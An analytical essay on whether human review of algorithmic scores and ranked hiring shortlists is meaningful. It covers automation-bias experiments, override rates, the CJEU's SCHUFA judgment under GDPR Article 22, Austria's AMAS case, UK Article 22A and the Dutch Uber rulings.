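*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that distinguishes between good and bad advice. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then got advice that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, tested in 2025, with 702 young people with some university education from nine countries, tested in 2022.

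In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. They may have followed wrong advice so rarely partly because they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training and knowledge of AI helped them. A simpler explanation is that they were better at the task and needed less advice. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77% right, against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. The public changed their answers about as often with an AI (12.1% of trials) as with a human analyst (11.1%), counting both good and bad advice.

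Concern about what others think can also push people away from the machine. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted images with AI recommendations, and those with reason to worry about how others would judge them relied on the AI less. The difference was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations that the other workers accepted. Human reviewers don't always spoil good advice, either. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where bankers had the final say over an AI's investment advice and, contrary to a common fear, did not override it inefficiently.

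### Override rates in public services

Outside experiments, the usual measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the system's output. The lowest well-known figure comes from Polish job centres. According to GISWatch, they used a tool that scored unemployed people between 2014 and 2019. It sorted them into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could accept or refuse the assigned profile. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they refused it in just under 1 case in 100.

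According to AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, clerks followed the tool mainly because they mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The ministry had intended the tool as advice but also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, and every override made their decisions less uniform.

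Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner, and the rating affects the protection the women get. The research foundation Eticas, which began an outside audit in 2021, reports in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times for a 2024 investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. The figures may be similar because both come from the same official data.

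Eticas concludes that officers are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. According to The Star, a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. We can't call these failures of human review without knowing whether the officers had information that should have made them raise the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* cites critics who complain that some officers rely on the software blindly and that few have training in gender-based violence.

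Override rates can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. A rate from the first months after launch may therefore be a poor guide to what reviewers do three years later.

### What 97% agreement can show

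Suppose an employer's software gives a yes or no for each applicant and is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who judges the same applicants without seeing the output is right 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

**agreement = (0.90 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%**

An override rate of 26% would be normal for this reviewer. If the employer's records show 97% agreement, the override rate is only 3%, and the 23-percentage-point difference needs an explanation.

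One possible explanation is that the manager and the software misjudge the same applicants, because they usually work from the same CV. In this table, their accuracy stays at 80% and 90%, and only the overlap between their mistakes changes.

| Overlap of mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never wrong about the same applicant | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Independent | 72% | 2% | 74% |
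| Reviewer shares all the software's mistakes | 80% | 10% | 90% |

A reviewer who would be right 80% of the time without the software, and software that is right 90% of the time, can agree in at most 90% of cases. Even if the reviewer makes all the same mistakes as the software, the reviewer is also wrong in another 10% of cases, where the software is right. Agreement of 97% is possible only if their accuracy differs by no more than three points, so a reviewer who agrees that often must have changed some answers after seeing the output.

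A reviewer who knows that the software is right more often than they are may sensibly accept most of its verdicts, so doing so doesn't prove automation bias. Accuracy then rises from 80% to nearly 90%, but the reviewer's own judgement adds very little, which matters for whether a person was meaningfully involved.

The employer may also have underestimated the reviewer, who could be judging independently and still agree with the software most of the time. Two independent judges who are each right 98.5% of the time agree on 97% of cases. If most applications are easy to judge, for example because half the applicants for a nursing job aren't nurses, careful reviewers will agree with decent software nearly all the time.

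Agreement also rises when most applicants get the same result. Suppose software marks 20 of 400 applicants for interview and a reviewer picks 20 at random. On average, one person will be on both lists. The software and the reviewer will then disagree on 38 applicants and agree on 362, mostly because both reject them. The agreement rate is 90.5%, even though the reviewer has looked at neither the output nor the applicants. An employer who wants to know whether reviewers think for themselves should compare only the applicants each selected for interview.

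Chance agreement does not explain the Polish figure. In January 2018 HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, gave the shares of unemployed people in the three profiles as 2%, 65% and 33%. A clerk who assigned profiles at random in those proportions would agree with the computer 53% of the time, far below the 99% in the early statistics. The clerks had much the same information as the tool, since some of its data came from an interview at the job centre, and that would raise agreement. Still, lack of time and fear of supervisors seem a more plausible explanation for so few refusals than clerks really agreeing with the computer almost every time.

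An override rate can also understate how much a person influences the result. Someone who enters the answers that a system scores can change its output by changing an answer, and the record will then show that the person agreed with the system.

### Whether reviewers override the right cases

It is more useful to know whether reviewers depart from the output when it is wrong than how often they depart from it overall. In an experiment, researchers can count the people who start with the right answer and switch to a wrong one after seeing the advice, a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* traces to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. Employers can rarely do this, because nobody records what the manager would have thought without the ranking.

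*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who answer calls to a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decide which reports to investigate. A tool showed them a risk score for each report, but for a time a fault made it miscalculate some of the scores. The staff changed their behaviour when the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow it when the score shown was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the call itself and case records. A hiring manager who has only the CV that the software has already read is less able to spot a bad score.

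Evidence from hiring is less favorable to reviewers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of job tests at 15 service-sector firms. Where managers made more exceptions to the test results, the people they hired did worse on average. The managers may have trusted their instincts too much, or preferred qualities that the study didn't measure. According to the review, this doesn't mean that less human discretion is always better. But a high override rate doesn't prove that an employer's human review is good, since some overrides replace a sound recommendation with a prejudice.

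People may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias of that kind. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more careful.

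Managers who follow the software's advice selectively could produce unfair results even with a respectable override rate. A manager might reject the advice in a quarter of all cases, but mostly when it favours applicants the manager already doubts. Checking for this means breaking down the override rate by applicant group and by whether the advice favoured the applicant.

### How far the findings apply to ranked lists

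Most of this evidence comes from single suggestions. The aircraft experiment gave participants one answer to accept or reject, the Polish clerks saw one profile, and the Spanish police see one risk level. Gaudeul's professionals compared two graded applicants, the shortest possible ranking. Wilson and colleagues came closer to hiring practice by having people choose three of five candidates, but marked candidates as recommended rather than ranking them.

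Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters' use of ranked lists at Jobindex, the Danish job portal. Each list held 100 recommended candidates, and in 21,695 jobs (37%) the recruiters skipped it and ran their own searches. In the other jobs, they didn't simply contact the top-ranked candidates. If they had, the ratio of women's chances to men's would have been 0.71, where 1 means equal chances, but among the people they actually contacted from the list it was 0.79. The screens hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters can hardly have been picking out women by name. However, the recruiters chose which lists to use.

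An override is also harder to define for a ranked list. A manager who invites the applicant in 7th place but not the one in 3rd hasn't rejected a verdict on either, because the software ranked the 20 without specifying how many to invite. An employer could instead count how many of the top five get an interview. A manager who chose five of the 20 at random would pick 1.25 of the top five on average. Picking four or five of them in vacancy after vacancy would need explaining, just as 97% agreement does. The explanation might be good software, deference to it, or a position effect like the one Sühr and colleagues found among online participants.

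Findings about commission errors probably apply to the 20 applicants on the manager's screen. If people let an AI break ties between similar candidates, they are likely to let the order of a list break them too, and Gaudeul's results suggest that they will use their own judgement more when applicants clearly differ. For the 380 applicants below the cut-off, the relevant findings are those about omission errors. Training didn't reduce these errors among pilots, even though they could have found the missed event on another instrument. The manager is worse off than the pilots because the screen stops at 20 names and there is no other source to check.

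## Whether the ranking is itself the decision under European law

A ranking can count as an automated decision under EU law even if a person then chooses from it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Whether that reasoning extends from loans to ranked shortlists depends mostly on what happens to people with low ranks. In the hiring example, the 380 applicants whom the manager never sees have a strong argument that the ranking was itself the decision, while the 15 whom the manager read about and turned down have a weak one unless the manager simply followed the order.

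### The three conditions in Article 22

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as applying only when three conditions all hold: (1) there is a decision; (2) it is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling; and (3) it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

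The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as examples of what the rule covers. Employers can argue that the last four words exclude most hiring, since a manager usually intervenes. But the phrase doesn't specify whether a person has to intervene in each applicant's case or only somewhere in the recruitment round.

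If each applicant's case counts separately, the 380 rejections arguably meet all three conditions even without case law. The SCHUFA judgment weakens the argument that picking five people was the only decision, because under it an automated step before a person's choice can itself be a decision.

### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The company also outlined its method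 in general terms, but it refused to disclose which facts went into the score and how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy.

SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22.

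The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that somebody will repay. It reasoned that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and that the preamble says a decision "may include a measure". The court also found the condition of sole automation met, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated.

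The remaining question was whether the score significantly affected OQ, which depended on how banks used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that a score with such a "determining role" affects people significantly, so producing it is itself a decision.

This changes where the human involvement has to be. The judges examined SCHUFA's scoring rather than whether a bank employee was meaningfully involved in refusing the loan, and they considered the bank only when they asked how much the score mattered. The result would have been the same if an employee had signed every refusal. Employees would matter only if they departed from the scores often enough that the bank no longer drew strongly on them. Verfassungsblog finds it curious that the court dealt with the score's influence under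 the heading of effects, when the real dispute was whether a score is a decision at all.

The judges also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ. The bank would have to, but generally couldn't, because it hadn't calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one company score people and another reject them.

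The ruling also confirmed the data protection authorities' reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, and Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, treats the scholarly debate on that point as settled. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether one did. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law authorised the scoring, because the relevant statute regulates the use of scores and not their production.

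### How strong "strongly" has to be

The Court of Justice did not set a percentage threshold. Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but the Court did not say whether refusal in 80% of cases would have been. A practitioner writing on Mondaq asks what "draws strongly" means in practice and which features would identify it.

Translation adds to the uncertainty. The language of the case was German, and the German text uses *maßgeblich* both where the English has "strongly" and where it has "determining". *Maßgeblich* usually means decisive or authoritative. *Impact of the CJEU's Schufa judgment on the use of AI*, by the law firm CMS, gives the test as whether the score "significantly" influences the final decision, which sounds easier to meet. A manager might give a ranking significant weight without letting it decide anything. The German wording and the facts of the case both suggest that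 this would not be enough.

### The argument for treating a ranking the same way

The argument that carries the SCHUFA ruling over to hiring has five steps:

1. Software that ranks applicants by predicted suitability is profiling them.
2. The software produces the ranking without a person.
3. An automated result is itself a decision if whoever acts on it draws strongly on it.
4. Employers draw strongly on the ranking, because they turn down almost everyone below the cut-off.
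5. Losing the chance of an interview significantly affects an applicant.

It follows that the ranking is a solely automated decision about each person below the cut-off, whoever picks the five interviewees.

Few people would deny that such software profiles applicants or that losing an interview matters to them. Employers have stronger objections based on how their case differs from SCHUFA's. SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, whereas many employers run the software themselves. A rank also differs from a score because it depends on who else applied. The finding about "almost all cases" concerned German banks, so somebody would have to prove the equivalent for each employer.

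### Employers that run the software themselves

The court's formal answer in SCHUFA covers a credit agency that sends a score to a third party. An employer that both ranks the applicants and chooses among them can argue that the gap the ruling closed doesn't exist in its case, because Applicant 212 knows whom to ask and the employer either has the information or can demand it from its software vendor.

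The point about information is reasonable, but the judges were also concerned about evasion. An employer can separate ranking from choosing within one office as easily as two companies can between them. It would be strange if Article 22 covered an employer that bought scores from an agency but not one that produced the same scores itself. Austria's highest administrative court has since applied the SCHUFA test to a public body that ran its own system, so the objection has failed in one member state.

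Some vendors resemble SCHUFA, for example those that keep their own database of candidates and sell employers ready-made scores. The ruling fits them directly. The lawyer Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that it puts the duty to comply with Article 22 on the credit agency as well as the lender, so such a vendor could not leave compliance to its customers.

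### Ranks that depend on the other applicants

OQ's score didn't depend on other loan applicants, but a rank depends on who else applied. An employer might therefore argue that the rank is not a judgment on applicant 212, and that the employer itself decided to look at only 20 people.

But banks also choose their own thresholds. Verfassungsblog describes lenders that automatically refuse anyone who scores below a threshold. A bank with a lower threshold would not have refused OQ for a score of 85.96%, yet the Court of Justice still treated the score as the decision. A rank also comes from an individual score, which is an evaluation of that person regardless of how the other candidates scored.

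A ranking with a fixed cut-off constrains the manager more than SCHUFA's score constrained the banks, which could still lend to someone with a poor score.

### Proving that the ranking led to the rejections

"Almost all cases" is hard to apply to hiring because employers turn down nearly everyone. With 400 applicants and five interviews, employers reject 98.75% of applicants whatever method they use. The table compares three managers who each invite five people, on the assumption that the first manager's preferences are unrelated to the ranking.

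| How the manager chooses | Invited from below 20th place | Rejection rate below 20th place |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reads all 400 files and ignores the ranking | 4.75 on average | 98.75% |
| Reads all 400 but mostly picks from the top 20 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Sees only the top 20 | 0 | 100% |

All three managers reject "almost all" low-ranked applicants, including the one who ignores the software. In lending, where a bank can approve every good application, a refusal rate near 100% is much stronger evidence of the score's influence. An employer or a court should therefore look at which ranks get invited. If 95% of applicants rank below 20th place and none of them are invited over many vacancies, the ranking is probably the decision.

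If managers can scroll through the full ranking, there is some doubt about whether it was decisive, because they might simply agree with good software. A court doesn't need statistics to see that the ranking was decisive if there is a fixed cut-off.

The finding in SCHUFA concerned only poor scores, and nobody had to show that banks lend to everyone with a good one. So an employer can't defend its treatment of the 380 by showing that the manager also turned down 15 of the top 20. It can use that fact to defend its treatment of those 15, because they were refused interviews despite their high ranks, so a high rank didn't determine who got an interview. This defence fails if the manager takes the top five for every vacancy.

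### Wide and narrow readings of the ruling

*Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), a press release that the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information issued on the day of the judgment, applies the ruling to many kinds of AI and uses the pre-sorting of job applications as an example. The press release says that the results of such sorting, which are only suggestions "at first glance", can themselves count as decisions if they play a decisive role. Unless the person who makes the final choice has the expertise and time to question the result, the employer has to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions, such as explicit consent.

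A press release by one German regional authority doesn't bind courts, but it shows employers in Hamburg how their regulator sees shortlisting software. The commissioner compares AI with SCHUFA where the AI has developed criteria that people can barely understand, but the Court of Justice did not make this a condition. An employer could give two points for a degree and one for each year of experience, and let software reject everyone outside the top 20. Anyone could understand this method, but the 380 rejected applicants would have no more chance than if a neural network had ranked them.

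CMS is more cautious, warning employers against applying the ruling to every AI product and recommending that they check the three conditions each time. Its example is Microsoft Purview, which can flag risky handling of company data. CMS argues that Purview assesses actions, not individual staff, and that a person has to investigate before the employer warns or dismisses anyone. This is a good reason to think that Article 22 doesn't cover all AI at work, but it hardly helps an employer with a ranked shortlist, because ranking software does assess individuals and nobody investigates the ones at the bottom. CMS also agrees with the Hamburg regulator that the person making the final decision needs expertise and enough time.

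A Verfassungsblog article welcomes the ruling but identifies a practical problem. The same score may be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion but not when another treats it as one factor among several. A credit agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it can't know how its customers will use the score. The article suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions. It cites American law, which requires agencies to disclose credit scores and the main factors behind them, however lenders use the scores.

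Employers that rank applicants themselves have less of an excuse, because they know in advance whether the screen shows only 20 names, and their records can show how far managers usually scroll. A vendor that sells scores to a hundred employers is in much the same position as SCHUFA. Martinović examines the ruling's implications for recruitment and management by algorithm, and notes that critics say the ruling creates "systemic fissures" in the GDPR.

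### Austria's algorithm for job-seekers

The closest test so far comes from the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), Austria's public employment service. From 2016 it developed a system called AMAS, which used facts such as age, sex, education, health and previous work to estimate each job-seeker's chances of finding work and group people by whether those chances were high, medium or low. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the lowest group could still get 90–95% of the support measures but not expensive specialised training.

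AMS planned to require its advisers to use the system from January 2021. They would discuss the result with each job-seeker, record any disagreement and make the final classification themselves. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system unless AMS found a proper legal basis by January. It argued that AMS's internal guidelines could not rule out advisers relying on the score alone, and that short appointments might lead them to adopt the score routinely. A federal administrative court overturned the ban in December 2020 because the advisers made the final decision.

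The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, waited for the SCHUFA judgment and reversed the lower court's decision two weeks after it. It held that AMAS could be an automated decision even though advisers made the final classification, since the banks in the SCHUFA case also had the final say. It reasoned that the separation between calculating a score and acting on it might be purely formal. The lower court had found that training and guidelines kept advisers from adopting results unquestioned. The higher court accepted that this might show the classification didn't rest on AMAS alone, but said AMAS could still have been decisive.

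The judges did not decide whether AMAS was decisive. They sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered, how much weight those factors had and how advisers were supposed to use the score. They added that the employment service's governing statute contained no provision authorising an automated decision, which would matter if AMAS proved decisive.

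On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for AMS. In the passages that PPC Land quotes, the court found that the advisers' role was substantive: they always interviewed the job-seeker first and were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score where necessary. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction, and AMS monitored whether advisers routinely accepted scores. *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation by the German research network NEGZ, lists further safeguards, including an ombudsman's office and training that presented the score as a second opinion.

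By the time of the ruling, AMS had already deleted the data and abandoned the project, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. The lower court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) noted that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

Employers can take some hope from the judgment, but its evidence for what advisers would have done is rather weak. AMAS ran only as a pilot and never became compulsory. The court relied on rules, training and controls, and saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite these. Data on how often advisers changed a score would have been more convincing, since the Polish job-centre clerks were also free to overrule their computer and hardly ever did.

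Even if the ruling is accepted in full, it protects only some shortlists. It went in favour of AMAS because AMS advisers were supposed to interview every job-seeker and could correct every score. A hiring manager who studies the top 20 and regularly departs from their order is in a similar position for those 20. But nobody interviews the other 380 applicants or can correct their scores before the rejection emails go out, so the ruling's reasoning does not extend to them.

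### Later cases about credit scores

A person who relies on the SCHUFA ruling has to identify an actual decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) made this clear in June 2026 in a case about a credit agency. A mail-order retailer had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and he later asked the agency for information about its automated decision-making. The lower court held that he was entitled to the information because the score was a decisive factor in how the agency's customers dealt with people.

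The higher court disagreed. Nobody had established whether the retailer had made a decision about this man, what it was or how it had affected him. The mere possibility of someone using a score against a person is not enough, as the court had already held in several rulings since December 2025. It sent the case back without deciding whether he had a right to the information.

A rejected job applicant can meet this requirement more easily, because the rejection email is a concrete decision. It is harder to show that the rejection followed from the ranking. Applicant 212 probably doesn't know their rank, the cut-off or whether anyone opened their file, yet they need those facts to prove that they are entitled to information about an automated decision. The GDPR partly addresses this problem by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, a duty that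 the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated in the SCHUFA judgment. A regulator can therefore ask the employer for its records.

German courts are also still working out the test. In July 2025, more than a year and a half after the SCHUFA ruling, the Munich Higher Regional Court issued an order addressing when producing a score counts as an automated decision. Bavaria's data protection commissioner for public bodies drew attention to the order (Bayerischer Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz, 2025).

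### What the employer would have to explain

If the ranking is an automated decision, applicant 212 can ask for meaningful information about its logic. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice ruled on what that involves. Vienna's administrative court had asked whether a company must disclose the personal data it used, the parts of the algorithm needed to understand the result, and the connection between the data and the assessment.

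The Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula doesn't satisfy this duty. According to Compliance Kit's *Algorithmic Discrimination in Recruiting*, the ruling also means that a company can't refuse just by citing trade secrets. SCHUFA had refused on roughly those grounds to tell OQ what went into her score.

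Explaining a rank requires more information than explaining a score. An employer could tell applicant 212 which of their answers the software used, how those answers led to a score of, say, 48, and that the 20th-placed applicant scored 71.3. The applicant could then see whether the software had missed a qualification, and whether correcting the mistake would have been enough to reach the shortlist. The employer could provide all of this without identifying the other applicants.

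### The proposed rewording of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a new version of Article 22. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. An automated decision that is necessary for a contract would be lawful even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's chamber of labour in Brussels, says the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also objects to moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

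National governments seem less keen on the change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, went to national delegations for discussion a week later. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a Council draft appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on the package's separate AI proposal on 7 May. By June the two halves of the package had "diverged sharply", according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. The rewording of Article 22 was then still only a proposal.

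Even the Commission's version would not change whether a ranked shortlist counts as an automated decision, so the 380 rejections would be classified as they are now. It concerns when organisations may automate decisions, and it keeps the three concepts the SCHUFA ruling depends on, which are a decision, sole automation and significant effect.

The Commission's wording might make automation easier for the employer to justify, however. At present, an employer that relies on the contract exception has to explain why automation was necessary when its staff could have read all 400 applications in about 20 hours. Under the new wording, the fact that people could have done the work would no longer count against the employer. It would still have to show that ranking 400 people was necessary for a contract that nearly all of them will never get.

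## What makes human involvement meaningful

A person is meaningfully involved in a decision if they consider the individual case and can change the result before it takes effect. Even where a ranking isn't itself the decision under the SCHUFA ruling, the rejection that follows is automated unless someone was involved in this way. The UK regulator applies the test to each applicant separately, so if a reviewer considers only 20 of 400 ranked applicants, the decisions about those 20 can be human while the other 380 are automated.

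### From the 2018 guidelines to Article 22A

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the article by having someone sign whatever the software produces. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines' warning against "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require oversight that is more than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. In a passage that Zwenne (2022) quotes in lecture slides, they add that a decision isn't solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision.

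The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use special category data, and Article 22C lists the safeguards required for every significant automated decision based on personal data. Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to settle whether a person's choice from a ranked shortlist counts.

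Under Article 22A, unlike the old law, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must also consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance, explains that profiling is often complex, which makes its results hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. A manager can check a claim that an applicant has no driving licence, but has little basis for disputing a suitability score of 48. The requirement weakens an employer's case that human involvement was meaningful if its managers see little except the score, though it doesn't make every decision that uses a score automated.

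The Act sets a much easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A manager who could have scrolled down to applicant 212, but didn't, would pass that test. Employers must meet the stricter test, which requires a person to have been involved in taking the decision.

### Six ways a review can fail

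The British and Dutch regulators' criteria together cover six elements: authority, competence, information, time, consideration of the case and timing. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens stresses that its document isn't a checklist, and the ICO calls its own criteria non-exhaustive. Still, a review that entirely lacks any one of the six is unlikely to be meaningful.

**Authority.** The reviewer has to be free to change the result in practice as well as on paper. The Dutch document describes an insurance claims intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide for the policyholder too often. The assessors can formally overrule the algorithm, but the instruction discourages them from doing so in the policyholder's favour. The Polish job-centre clerks who feared trouble with their supervisors had a similar problem. In hiring, a company rule that managers see only the top 5% of candidates removes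 their authority over the rest. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists independence alongside authority for similar reasons.

**Competence.** The ICO expects reviewers to be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives a recruitment example in which software infers leadership qualities from an applicant's writing style and gives the cover letter a 9. The assessor interviews the applicant and, from experience, thinks the applicant lacks those qualities. But the assessor can't explain this impression with the apparent precision of a number, and starts to doubt it. An assessor who knew how little a cover letter reveals about leadership would find it easier to stick to their own judgment.

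**Information.** In another of the authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The assessor can correct the result because they have information the algorithm lacked. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to judge whether other facts matter. The ICO seems less demanding in its draft, where it asks reviewers to consider the data and factors behind the decision but doesn't require new ones. A manager who has only the CV that the software scored can still spot a misread date, but won't discover that a gap in the CV was due to illness if the application form had no question about gaps.

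**Time.** The Dutch authority also warned that time constraints and unclear interfaces can affect decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. A manager with two hours for 400 applications can spend 18 seconds on each. But a fixed minimum time would make little sense, because a few seconds may be enough to see that an applicant for a nursing post isn't a nurse, but not to weigh answers to six interview questions.

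Meaningful involvement requires the person to consider the results. A manager with authority, training, full files and enough time can still approve every result without reading anything. This is hard to detect afterwards, because the system may record careful and careless approvals in the same way. The ICO therefore advises organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved.

The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision. In an example from the ICO, a bank's software sets credit limits, and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO concludes that the bank's decisions lack meaningful human involvement. An appeals route is one of the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions, so offering one doesn't make the original decision a human one. If applicant 212 complains and a manager reads the file a week later, the interview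 places may already be full.

### Why the court called Uber's reviews symbolic

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal tested a company's claim that its staff reviewed every case, when it ruled on three linked lawsuits by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, which cut off their income from the app. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), the drivers received a notice but had no personal contact with Uber and no chance to give their side.

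Uber argued that its risk team in Kraków investigated by hand each time the software flagged possible fraud. If so, people were involved in every deactivation, whereas most employers could not claim that a person considers every candidate at the bottom of a ranking. The lower court accepted this defence, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The appeal court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and then used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

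Uber lost on this point because it described the Kraków team's procedure without showing that the procedure made a difference. The court didn't need to establish that the team did nothing. An employer that claims its managers review all 400 applications would be in a similar position if it couldn't point to any low-ranked applicant whom a manager had moved up.

In the other two cases, Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the app allocated rides, and Uber's drivers asked about ride matching, pricing and their average ratings. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions too, including the allocation of rides and the fraud scores. It ruled eight months before the SCHUFA judgment.

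The court interpreted the right to an explanation of automated decision-making as applying only to decisions that Article 22 covers. A deactivation would have fallen outside Article 22 if a member of staff had heard the driver, weighed the evidence and been free to restore the account. The driver could still have asked for their personal data, but could not have used this right to ask for the logic behind the decision.

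For decisions covered by the rule, the companies argued that explaining their fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help people get around it. The court found their refusal to explain disproportionate to the harm that unexplained dismissals do to workers, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

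In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes that it ever automated permanent deactivations and has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

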